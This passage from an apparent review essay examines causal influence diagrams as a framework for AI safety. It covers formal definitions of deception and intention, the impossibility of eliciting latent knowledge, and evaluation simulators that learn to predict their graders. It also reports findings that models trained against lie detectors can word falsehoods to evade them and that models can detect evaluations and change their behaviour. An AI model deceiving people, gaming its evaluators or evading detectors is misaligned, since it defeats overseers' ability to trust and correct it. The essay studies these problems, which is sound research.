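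Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised them all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm once C-4 was mentioned. The added sentence changed both what the user knew and whether the prompt named C-4. A control prompt that named C-4 without mentioning the user's knowledge would help separate the effects of these two changes.

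### Deception

Ward and other co-authors had already used intention to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate that definition for structural causal games. An agent $S$ deceives an agent $T$ about a proposition $\varphi$ if:

1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision;
2. $T$ believes $\varphi$, and $\varphi$ is false;
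3. $S$ does not believe $\varphi$.

Belief here is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes $\varphi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\varphi$ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that $\varphi$ is false.

In their first example, an agent $S$ is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. $S$ knows whether it is strong, and chooses to defend or retreat. Another agent, $T$, sees only that choice, and wants to attack only if $S$ is weak. $S$ gets a utility of 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In one equilibrium, $S$ always defends and $T$ attacks only if $S$ retreats.

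A weak $S$ gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating and being attacked. If $T$ were certain not to attack, a weak $S$ would retreat and get 3, so it defends to prevent the attack. $T$ acts as though it had seen that $S$ was strong, and would have attacked had it seen that $S$ was weak. $T$ therefore falsely believes that $S$ is strong.

$S$ defends whatever its strength, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its strength, and the third condition holds. The definition requires only that $S$ doesn't believe the falsehood, so it also covers a bluffer who doesn't know the truth.

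Sahbane and colleagues' conditions may be too broad. Suppose a shop's chatbot truthfully tells a customer that some shoes are in stock, in order to make a sale. The customer buys them partly because they mistakenly believe the price will rise tomorrow. If the chatbot doesn't share this belief, all three conditions hold, even though the chatbot did not cause the belief. A fourth condition, that $S$'s action caused the false belief, would exclude this case.

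The definition implies two graphical conditions for deception. There must be a directed path from $S$'s decision through $T$'s decision to $S$'s utility, or $S$ can't intend to cause $T$'s decision. $T$ also must not observe whether $\varphi$ is true, or $T$ couldn't act on a false belief about it. Cutting the path from $S$'s decision to $T$'s therefore prevents deception, but it also prevents $S$ from teaching or advising $T$.

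Sahbane and colleagues compared this remedy, a path-specific objective, with a *shield*. The shield starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it only with better policies that pass a check for deception. In the game above, both methods produced the best honest policy, while ordinary training produced the deceptive policy.

In a second game, $S$ knew a number and $T$ had to guess it after hearing $S$'s report. $S$ usually gained from a correct guess, but 10% of the time it gained more from a particular wrong one. Ordinary training again produced deception. With the path cut, $S$ had no way to affect its utility, so it learned nothing. The shield still found the best honest policy, but it had to check every possible setting of the game, which might be infeasible in a larger game.

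According to the Causal Incentives project, the original 2023 paper also included experiments with reinforcement learning and language models. Such demonstrations are now mainly of historical interest. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes deception as an empirically demonstrated risk in language models and AI agents. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. This is a problem for intention tests because a model may react to the test itself instead of to the outcome the tester guaranteed.

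*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception without requiring intention, as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition is easier to apply to language models, because an evaluator can measure false beliefs without establishing why the model caused them. But it is less useful for distinguishing planned deception from a harmful side effect.

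### Truthful answers and honest answers

A system can also give false answers without trying to influence anyone's decision, because its training rewarded answers that people judged correct. In 2021, Paul Christiano and co-authors posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or training a capable system to report honestly what it believes, even about things people can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, formalizes the problem with two CIDs, $\mathcal{M}^*$ for the true environment and $\mathcal{M}^A$ for the environment as the agent believes it to be.

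Asked about a variable $Y$, the agent gives a *truthful* answer $y$ if $Y = y$. The answer is *honest* if it is the agent's best guess, so that for every other possible answer $\hat{y}$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \geq \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D).$$

A football referee who relies on 99% accurate linesmen will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong because he lacks information. A referee who wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes may also be honest and wrong, but because he has a false model of the world.

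The paper's Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that rule out both kinds of error. If the agent's observations are enough to determine $Y$, and its regret is low enough across a wide range of changes to the environment, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's result that an agent with low regret must have a nearly correct causal model. The true model gives the right answer a probability of 1, so if the agent's error is below one half, the right answer must be its best guess. The restrictions on Richens and Everitt's result apply to the theorem too, including the condition that the agent's answer affects nothing in the environment except its utility.

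Rewarding true answers seems a good way to train honesty. Even an agent that is unsure of the truth does best by giving its best guess. But people can reward only the answers they can check.

### The bug that the engineer misses

Suppose a company trains a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct. An engineer labels the training code, and every label is right. The model could learn to output whether the code is correct or to predict the engineer's label. The company then uses the model on 100 new pieces of code, 20 of which contain a subtle bug that the model can find but the engineer can't.

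| What the model learned to say | Training score | New code, judged by the truth | New code, judged by the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is correct | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| What the engineer would say | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Friedl and colleagues call a model of the second kind an *evaluation simulator*. It is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, which they define as occurring when an agent performs optimally by the intended objective in the training environments, but in some new environment performs optimally by a different objective and very badly by the intended one. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin is another example. A model that couldn't understand the new code would not be an example, because it would fail from a lack of ability.

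Theorem 5.2 generalises the example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training environments but makes some elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The company might respond by adding the harder code to the training set, but if the same engineer labels it, the evaluation simulator will then score higher in training than the honest model. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest.

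Unpredictable mistakes do less harm. Suppose the engineer misses a certain kind of bug 10% of the time, at random. A model that recognises the bug still gets more reward by reporting it, because the engineer agrees 90% of the time. If the engineer misses it 60% of the time, the model gets more reward by calling the code correct.

### How strong is the impossibility theorem?

A training method is "indifferent" between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. Given this condition, Theorem 5.2 follows easily from the fact that both policies score 100%. The theorem shows that developers can't be certain of getting an honest agent, but it doesn't show that a dishonest one is likely.

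The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based training method that depends only on behaviour can guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't quite establish this, because a learning algorithm that depends only on behaviour need not be indifferent between two policies with the same training score. It might reliably favour one of them, perhaps the simpler one. The broader claim holds only as long as nobody can show that a learning algorithm favours the honest policy.

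*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews some evidence for a helpful preference in neural networks. In the experiments it reviews, networks favour simple patterns, and strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of its errors. If a model already has a clear concept of correct code, it may learn to say what is correct more easily than it learns to imitate one engineer in detail. But Harris and colleagues point out that systematic errors can also have simple descriptions. For example, "agree with the user" is a simple rule, and feedback that rewards flattery encourages models to learn it.

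They propose telling the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, and then describing an ideal evaluator when people use it. This makes evaluation simulation somewhat useful. In one experiment, a model judged users' answers to simple addition problems, and each prompt included a label for how easily the evaluator could be swayed. For the most suggestible evaluators, agreeing with a wrong answer earned more reward than correcting it. The researchers then tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all. The false-positive rate, their measure of wrongly agreeing with the user, averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Results varied widely between training runs, and three of the nine kept the original model's habit of agreeing.

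In a second experiment, they trained a model only on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When asked for unbiased writing, it was even-handed 64.8% of the time, against 49.8% without labels. The original model, which had not been trained on the slanted articles, was even-handed 82% of the time, so the labels offset only part of the added bias. Neither task required the model to reveal something its evaluators couldn't check. Even with labels, the model has to extrapolate correctly to an evaluator better than any in its training data.

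Feedback based on a model's internal activity might also avoid the theorem's conclusion. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent only by the policies it would follow, so their formal agents have no internal activity to inspect. If an honest model and an evaluation simulator differ internally, developers could reward the honest model over the simulator. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this approach.

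*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes models that gave the same verdict every time after reinforcement learning, although a probe could still read what they knew from their internal activity. It also cites a finding that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable when its score contributes to the reward, provided that the training algorithm can't adjust the model directly through the probe. But *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) shows that models trained with a lie detector can learn to word falsehoods so that the detector misses them. Training with a lie detector is safest when the detector is accurate and the model is kept close to an honest reference model.

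The probe can have the same ambiguity. Developers who fit a probe to the engineer's labels can't tell whether it tracks if code is correct or if the engineer would think it is, because the two coincide on all the labelled code. They could separate the two by planting subtle bugs that the engineer doesn't know about. This would work for the kinds of bug that developers know how to plant. For bugs that nobody can recognise, they would still have to rely on the probe generalising correctly.

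### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the problem by removing the evaluator. They propose training a predictor to estimate the Bayesian posterior probability that a statement is true, which is the probability obtained by updating prior beliefs on a fixed set of data. Training does not reward the predictor for pleasing a reader or for what happens after it answers.

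The first part of the argument concerns accuracy. Ordinary text mixes facts with what people say about them, so the proposal is to rewrite most of the text as records of who said what, such as "the engineer said this code is correct". Whether the code *is* correct becomes a separate hidden variable that helps to explain the record, so people can ask about the code itself instead of the engineer's opinion. A second component, the *explainer*, proposes hidden variables in natural language, and the predictor estimates their probabilities.

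The second part concerns safety. Training must be *consequence-invariant*, which roughly means that it may teach the predictor to forecast the effects of its answers but may not favour a predictor because of those effects. When people use the system, a guardrail withholds any answer that, according to the predictor, would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the risk of the harm above a chosen limit, compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces one:

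$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their distance from the training target. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. For example, if $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

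The proof takes a few lines if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is assumed to exist, but the bound is useful only if the product is small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number directly. They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be modest because nothing in consequence-invariant training directly favours dangerous predictors. The argument also assumes that the data are informative, that nobody has selected them to cause harm, and that the posterior itself identifies the relevant dangers. It does not cover deliberate misuse or harm from honest mistakes.

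One example from Bengio and colleagues is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 remarks to each of 100 users before serious harm resulted. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this calculation only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

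But the main worry is errors with a common cause. If people usually misjudged such remarks, a predictor that had learned to report what people usually think would make all 10,000 errors. The chance of all the errors would then be about the chance of learning that one habit, which a predictor has an obvious opportunity to learn from human writing. Bengio and colleagues reply that facts explain the data better than opinions do, because a single fact can account for what many different sources say. They describe this as an assumption that researchers should test. The assumption resembles the hope that a code-checking model will find it easier to learn whether code is correct than what the engineer would say about it.

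If training did reach the posterior on every question, Theorem 5.2 wouldn't apply, because the objective would single out one set of answers. The proposal specifies what such an objective must achieve but doesn't give a complete method for building it. Bengio and colleagues also say they have only partly solved eliciting latent knowledge, since the predictor might have internal beliefs that the explainer can't express.

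### Different concepts and disputed beliefs

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the people questioning it use the same variables to describe the world. The engineer and the model must both have a variable for whether code is correct, and that variable must have the same meaning for both. It is unclear what an honest answer to the engineer's question would be if an advanced system organised its knowledge differently. Friedl and colleagues leave this to future work, perhaps using the incomplete-information games that allow agents to hold different models.

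They also cover only questions about the value of a variable, and they define an honest answer as a single best guess. A model that is 51% sure that a piece of code is correct and one that is 99% sure would both honestly answer "correct", though a user deciding whether to run the code would want to know the difference.

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. Some philosophers identify beliefs with internal representations, and others with dispositions to behave in certain ways. Friedl and colleagues try to stay neutral by treating an agent's beliefs as a causal model, which a sufficiently adaptable agent must encode in some form. They don't claim that such an agent has a mind.

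The choice between these views can change whether a system counts as dishonest. Suppose a model would give the same verdict whatever it observed, but a probe can read the right answer from its internal activity. If beliefs are internal representations, the model may know the right answer and fail to report it, which would make it dishonest. Under the behavioural definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, the model has no belief about the answer, because its verdict doesn't depend on what it observes.

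## Judging whether the framework works as a shared language

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues said that their work "provides a common language for incentive analysis". Four things would show that it does. Research groups with no authors in common would use the same definitions, and later results would build on earlier ones. People could state rival safety proposals as diagrams and compare them. Developers would build or audit AI systems differently because of the framework.

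### The working group

In his thesis acknowledgements, Carey recalls that he and Everitt discussed Pearl's causal models, which seemed relevant to AI safety, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2019. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain that they wanted a formal theory because training often shapes incentives in subtle and surprising ways. According to FHI, Everitt and Carey founded the working group in late 2020, with other members from Oxford and the University of Toronto.

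Carey and colleagues' tutorial slides from July 2023 and the slides for Richens and Everitt's talk in May 2024 each list thirteen members, eleven of whom appear on both lists. Of the 2024 members, only Everitt and Richens worked at Google DeepMind. The others were at seven universities: Oxford, Imperial College London, King's College London, New York, Barcelona, Chalmers and Chicago.

In July 2026, Carey's staff profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, listed him as a research manager and described causal models as his previous work (MATS, *Ryan Carey*). In late 2025, Everitt (2025) described himself as an AGI safety researcher at Google DeepMind who leads the group's project. Richens was on Google DeepMind's alignment team as of May 2026. Everitt, Richens, Ward, Hammond and Benthall, all on the 2024 list, each co-wrote a paper on causal models of agents in 2026.

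### Where the work appeared

By April 2025 the Causal Incentives project listed twenty papers on its website. Sixteen had appeared in journals or at conferences, not counting workshops:

| Venue | Field | Papers | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | artificial intelligence | 5 | |
| NeurIPS | machine learning | 2 | |
| AAMAS | multi-agent systems | 2 | |
| *Artificial Intelligence* | artificial intelligence | 2 | |
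| ICLR | machine learning | 1 | honourable mention for outstanding paper, 2024 |
| UAI | reasoning under uncertainty | 1 | |
| TARK | rationality and knowledge | 1 | best paper, 2023 |
| *Synthese* | philosophy | 1 | |
| SciPy | scientific software | 1 | |

The ICLR paper presents Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal world models, and the TARK paper is about agents that forget. Everitt co-wrote fourteen of the sixteen papers.

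This differs from much of the earlier theoretical research on AI agents, often called *agent foundations*. A large part of that work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and much of it circulated as the institute's own reports and as posts on online forums. There is some continuity, since Carey was a research fellow at MIRI in 2016 and 2017, according to his CV, and the working group also posts on the forums. But the group has sent most of its main results to academic reviewers, many of whom have no particular interest in AI safety. Peer review doesn't guarantee that a proof is right, as the faulty 1999 proof about value of information shows, but it has given specialists in causality and game theory a reason to read the work.

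### People close to the group

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues pointed to several earlier papers that used CIDs, but most of the authors had ties to them. Shane Legg co-wrote both the 2021 paper and one of the earlier ones, on learning a reward function. Marcus Hutter, who had worked with Everitt on reward tampering, co-wrote another with Michael Cohen. Everitt and colleagues thanked Cohen for his feedback on the 2021 paper, as well as Koen Holtman, who wrote a third paper that used CIDs.

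Much of the most substantial work in 2026 also comes from members and their co-authors. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* has a first author at the London School of Economics, but its other four authors include Ward, Everitt and Richens. Benthall and Lujan have applied SCIMs to economics and are building a software library, scikit-agent, for simulating policies and designing information systems. Both papers use the diagrams in their reasoning rather than only citing them.

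In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) go further by repairing part of the framework. Jørgensen and Weichwald work at the University of Copenhagen, and Hammond is now at the Cooperative AI Foundation. Jørgensen also wrote a 2023 paper on incentivised unfairness, which Carey's thesis lists among the papers that started from SCIMs.

Their paper returns to the actor-critic system that Christiano used to challenge incentive analysis. Neither part of the system pursues the reward directly. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that the whole system could also be drawn as a single agent that maximises reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues say they gave no argument for this. The 2026 paper argues for it using the theory of *causal abstraction*, which specifies when a simple causal model is faithful to a more detailed one. The single-agent diagram is faithful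 in this sense, so an analyst can use it to study the whole system's incentives.

The same method can show when a group of agents behaves like one agent with its own goal. Jørgensen and colleagues use it to measure how far different voting rules turn a set of voters into a collective agent. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues found that Drexler's proposal to combine many narrow AI services did not fit the diagrams well, and this method may help address that gap.

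Jørgensen and colleagues also changed the definitions. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. If each has its own utility node, then each node determines the other logically rather than causally, and nobody could change one without changing the other. They therefore remove utility nodes from the graph and treat a utility as a function of the remaining variables. This is a sensible correction, but anyone reading both their paper and *Agent Incentives* now has to translate between two sets of definitions.

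### Researchers who reached the same results separately

Everitt and colleagues posted their first proof about value of information in 2019. In a footnote to the 2021 paper, they report that two other teams independently discovered the same result in 2020. One was Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, and the other was Lee and Bareinboim, who also gave a criterion for problems with several decisions.

The second team had its own vocabulary. The central term is the *mixed policy scope*, which *Functional Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2023) defines as a collection of pairs $\langle X, C_X \rangle$. In each pair, $X$ is a variable that someone will control and $C_X$ is what they may observe when they set it. The analyst deletes the arrows into each $X$ and adds arrows from $C_X$, and the resulting graph must contain no loops.

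In the language of CIDs, $X$ is a decision and the arrows from $C_X$ are its information links. But a CID starts with the decisions already marked, because the analyst wants to predict a particular system, whereas a mixed policy scope leaves open which variables to control, because the aim is to find the best way to improve an outcome. For example, an analyst with a causal graph of a social media platform could use a mixed policy scope to ask whether controlling the posts, the notifications or both would increase clicks the most.

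*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, by Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, shows how far this parallel programme has developed. It describes the environment with an SCM, gives the agent a causal diagram of that environment, and studies how the agent can learn a good policy from recorded data, from experiments or by imitating an expert. This work aims to build better agents, whereas the working group mostly asks what an existing training setup rewards. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) also starts from an SCM. It represents what each agent is trying to do as an unobserved random term, where a CID would use a utility node.

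The independent proofs are strong evidence that the theorem is correct and answers a natural question. They are weaker evidence of a shared language, since each team wrote in its own terms. Those terms have been easy to translate, though, because both vocabularies rest on Pearl's causal models and d-separation. Lee later helped supervise part of Carey's doctorate, and in the chapter they worked on together, Carey, the working group's co-founder, adopted the other team's terms by using mixed policy scopes.

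### Unconnected authors

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) probably contains the clearest use of the framework by people outside the group. None of the five authors is on the group's lists. They wanted to steer a team of learning agents by guiding only one of them. For example, instructing every car merging onto a motorway may be impractical, but telling one to give way could be enough for the others to coordinate around it.

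Liu and colleagues draw this as a multi-agent influence diagram and work out which agents' policies depend on which. If the agents have no outside guidance, the dependencies form a loop, so agents that learn separately may settle on policies that don't fit together. Guiding one agent breaks the loop in their diagrams. They then train an extra component that feeds signals to the chosen agent, aiming to maximise

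$$U_{tot} = U_{task} + U_{sec},$$

where $U_{task}$ is the team's shared goal and $U_{sec}$ is an additional goal given only to that agent. Experiments in a simulated particle world and the card game Hanabi showed that the method worked. They also bore out what the diagrams implied about which learning methods would succeed.

Here the diagrams affected how researchers trained a system. But Liu and colleagues take their definitions from Koller and Milch, who published them long before the working group existed, and their purpose is to improve coordination. The paper therefore shows that influence diagrams are useful to researchers outside the group. It provides much less evidence about the newer concepts, such as the instrumental control incentive.

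In a CID, the analyst must decide which variables should contribute to utility and when their contributions can simply be added up. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, uses causal structure to answer these questions. For example, taking a headache pill is worth more to someone with a headache, but only because the pill relieves headaches. If we learned that the pill had no effect, its value should no longer depend on whether the person had a headache.

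Vassend defines the value of $x$ given $y$ as what $x$ adds once $y$ is in place, $u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y)$. He proposes that once we fix a variable's direct effects, its value should not depend on anything else except its causes. Suppose a doctor is considering an antibiotic for a patient with a known risk factor for bad reactions. If we know whether the antibiotic will relieve the symptoms and whether the patient will react badly, the risk factor is irrelevant to the value of giving the antibiotic. Vassend turns this rule into an algorithm that draws influence diagrams.

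Vassend cites two papers by Everitt and his co-authors as part of a related tradition, along with work by Howard and Matheson and by Shachter. He uses influence diagrams for their original purpose, to represent what a decision-maker values. His rule could still help someone drawing a CID, since the choice of utility nodes affects every incentive inferred from the diagram.

Other outsiders have taken up particular results. Ashton and Franklin, and Carroll and colleagues, used the instrumental control incentive to discuss manipulation. Ceriscioli and Mohan, Cifuentes, Nayebi, and Goyal and Yadav have extended or paralleled the theorems about world models, and none of them is on the group's lists either. The theorems may be spreading faster than the diagrams, because one can extend a theorem about agents in a Markov decision process without drawing an influence diagram.

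### The same words with other meanings

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Jipu Su, November 2026) cites the 2021 paper but calls its analysis "descriptive" and defines incentives differently. For Su, an incentive is an arrangement that someone installs in a running system, such as a larger computing budget that depends on verified results, and it counts only if it changes what the agent can do or what it receives. In a CID, an incentive is a property of the best policies for a given setup, whether or not anyone intended it.

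Su's experiment shows why the distinction matters. Across 240 runs with two language models, persuasive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded, while giving them more resources raised success on the hardest type of task from 60% to 100%. These results are evidence about what improves a model's performance, but they do not show what the model would gain by influencing its users or overseers, which is the question a CID is meant to answer.

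Researchers also disagree about what an agent is. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. A language model may deceive someone because its prompt gave it a reason to. Finding the mechanism inside the model that produces the deception would not be evidence of agency under this definition, because the objective may have come entirely from the prompt. Kenton and colleagues ask only whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects, so the same model could pass their test wherever its objective came from.

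The definitions of deception vary as well. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) treats persuasion, deception and coercion as three separate processes, and defines deception as feeding false information into another agent's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) instead treats deception as a kind of manipulation, and manipulation as a kind of persuasion. Both papers take their definitions from psychology and earlier evaluations. Both also require the influence to be deliberate, a condition that Ward and colleagues' definition of intention would make testable.

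Evaluators may have good reasons to prefer definitions in words, which are easier to explain to the people who judge transcripts and don't require anyone to specify a model's utility. But these terms are among those the framework's authors have worked hardest to define precisely, and recent evaluations have not settled on those definitions.

### Comparing proposals

CIDs do better at sorting out confused or competing ideas. Carey cites the work on path-specific objectives by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt as a good example. It described worries about users' preferences and about tampering with training data as cases of one problem, an incentive to control a delicate variable. It then showed that several seemingly unrelated remedies all remove the agent's credit for influencing such a variable.

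A more recent example is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. "Latent" means hidden, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that Christiano and his co-authors never specified from whom. In a causal influence diagram the analyst has to specify this, because a variable is observable at a decision if it has an arrow into that decision, and latent otherwise. When the astronomer Johann Galle first saw Neptune through a telescope in 1846, the telescope in effect added an arrow from the planet to his decision. Neptune was still latent for other astronomers, who had inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

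The paper applies this to an AI weather reporter. The AI receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks it whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so they can't reward an answer for being true. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to utility.

A second example shows why it matters whose knowledge is in question. A drone streams camera and laser-scanner data to its operator. The true shapes of the objects around it are latent for both the drone's AI and the operator, since neither observes them directly. But the AI can interpret the laser data and the operator can't, so the AI's guesses may be much better. The authors conclude that the relevant variables are those hidden from whoever is asking the question, whether or not they are also hidden from the AI. Drawing the diagram made this ambiguity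 in the original problem easy to see, and clearing it up didn't require a theorem.

### Use in building and auditing systems

Carey's thesis aimed to introduce tools for thinking about safety, open up further theory, and provide specifications for designing safe systems. He judged that it had succeeded in introducing the tools but only partly succeeded in providing the specifications. By mid-2024, only a few later papers had tried to use incentive concepts in practical experiments. He mentions the tests of intention in language models and the simulated recommender, and cites a proposal by Sharkey and co-authors to use incentive concepts in safety audits.

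He suggests the main obstacle is that people often don't know enough to apply the criteria. To give a recommender a path-specific objective, its designers need to know either how the system represents its effect on users or how users' preferences would develop without it. Most leading AI systems have no explicit causal model, and data about users can be expensive to collect. Even if very adaptable agents contain a causal model, designers can't easily read or edit it. The redesigned system may also perform worse than the original, which gives a company a reason not to adopt it.

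Some safety questions, such as how to get an AI system to explain its decisions, also have little to do with incentives. A response incentive could show which observations an optimal system would react to, but not how much each one mattered or whether the system was able to explain itself.

An auditor also couldn't require a system to have no control incentives, because nearly every useful system has some. A recommender with no incentive to influence clicks, for example, would have no reason to recommend well. The auditor would have to choose particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a user's political opinions, and check each one. This is feasible for a short list, but the audit would miss any variable that nobody thought to include.

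Researchers who test language models have found their own ways to study incentives. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark that places the temptation in the working environment instead of in the prompt. Policy documents set out the official procedure, while logs and notes reveal a shortcut. The shortcut is permitted in two versions but helps with the task in only one. If a model takes the shortcut more often when it helps, the shortcut's usefulness is affecting the model's behaviour.

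An analyst could describe this design as removing the arrow from the shortcut to success and checking whether the policy changes, much as Kenton and colleagues recommend. A CID could have helped the designers check that the two versions differ only in that arrow. But the comparison makes sense without a diagram, which may be partly why CIDs have not spread further among experimenters.

Some of the group's own recent work has also moved away from the diagrams. The 2025 theorem about world models uses Markov decision processes, and the block-building tests of goal-directedness rely on simulations. Everitt nevertheless connected the theorem to the earlier causal work in a post about it. The group still asks much the same questions, but CIDs are now only one of several ways it answers them.

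*Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (2025) extended a different causal theory of games to players who move in turn, and compared it with a standard solution from economics in 100 games. The causal version did not improve the players' welfare. The paper warns that adding causal structure to a classical theory may have no practical value for AI agents. Hammond and colleagues' causal games are meant to predict what happens when someone changes the rules, so this result doesn't count directly against them. But it shows that a rigorous formalism can make no difference to the outcome, which is another reason to be cautious and ask for experiments.

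### The case for and against

The best argument for CIDs is that they make claims precise enough for others to find specific errors. Everitt says they make informal arguments crisp, and the history of the actor-critic example supports him. Christiano, who was not a member of the group, raised the problem. Kenton and colleagues found the missing decision, and Jørgensen and colleagues later justified the simpler diagram. The work took several years and involved people in different places, but each could see exactly what the last had left unresolved, which rarely happens in arguments about what an AI system "wants".

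Defenders can add that a young theory shouldn't be judged by how many companies use it. Howard defined the value of information in 1966, but analysts had no convenient way to draw it until the Gulf project seven years later.

The case against the framework as a shared language rests on who works on it and what they apply it to. Most of the people who did further work on the actor-critic puzzle were members of the group or wrote with one. Everitt's name is on nearly all the early papers, so the programme could slow considerably if he moved to other work, as Carey has. Experiments with CIDs have mostly used grids, simulated users and short conversations with older models. Outsiders who draw influence diagrams tend to use pre-2019 versions, and those who evaluate today's models for deception or manipulation mostly start from other definitions.

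On this evidence, CIDs are a working language for a small community of theorists, and outsiders can learn it well enough to correct errors in it. Most of what that community shares with other causal researchers comes from Pearl. The working group's additions are not yet standard among the people who train and test the most capable systems.
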